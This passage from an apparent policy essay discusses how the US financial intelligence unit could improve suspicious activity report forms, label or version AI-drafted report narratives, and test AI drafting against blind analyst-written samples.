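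But filling in boxes can become an empty ritual as easily as writing prose can. The American Bankers Association complains that the SAR and CTR forms are "full of boxes, unread by law enforcement" that still expose banks to penalties. The association has an obvious interest in shorter forms, and a search can still use a box that no person reads. Still, GAO partly agrees and has recommended dropping CTR fields that burden filers and are of little use to law enforcement.

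FinCEN could count how often users search or filter by each box on the form, and remove those that nobody has used for several years. It would also have to ask agencies that download the data which boxes they use, since they search it on their own systems. AI makes this more urgent, because a bank whose software fills in every box has less reason to complain about the useless ones.

The main objection is that a field can't hold an argument. Suppose the form had a box for "no evident business purpose" and the bank ticked it for the shop owner. The false claim about the wires would then be easier to find and count, but harder to question, because a tick gives no reasons. The British form avoids this problem by putting transactions in fields and reasoning in prose.

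### Labelling AI-written text

Labeling a narrative as AI-drafted helps a checker decide which reports to look at and lets an FIU compare the fault rates of AI-drafted and human-written reports. It doesn't make any sentence in the narrative easier to verify.

It would be more useful to label every report with the version of the drafting tool, so that FinCEN could respond to a mistake like the one about small importers by finding all the reports from that version. Car makers use serial numbers this way to recall faulty parts. Keeping the first draft, as California requires for police reports, would also show what the analyst changed. Storing either would cost almost nothing.

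A yes-or-no label for AI use will soon give readers little information if most banks use AI. The label provides one bit of information when half of all reports carry it but only 0.08 bits when 99% do, at which point readers will reasonably ignore it. A box stating that a person reviewed the text would be even less informative, since every bank would tick it.

Banks may also worry that readers will trust labelled reports less. A bank that labelled its reports honestly would then be worse off than one that let its analysts paste text from a chatbot and didn't disclose it. This would be less of a problem if the label went in a field that FinCEN used for sampling but didn't show to investigators.

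American policy currently focuses more on getting banks to adopt AI than on tracking it. FinCEN's proposal encourages generative AI and promises that responsible experiments with it won't by themselves put banks at greater risk of serious action. FinCEN also shares some of the banks' concerns that regulators' guidance on testing models is too burdensome for this work. The House letter objects that regulators have made banks run old and new systems in parallel, which removes much of the savings.

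That complaint is fair if a bank has to do everything twice, but a bank could instead have analysts write the narratives for 300 randomly chosen cases a year without seeing the AI's drafts, and then compare both versions with the evidence. This would cost a large bank very little and show whether the analysts find import contracts that the software misses.
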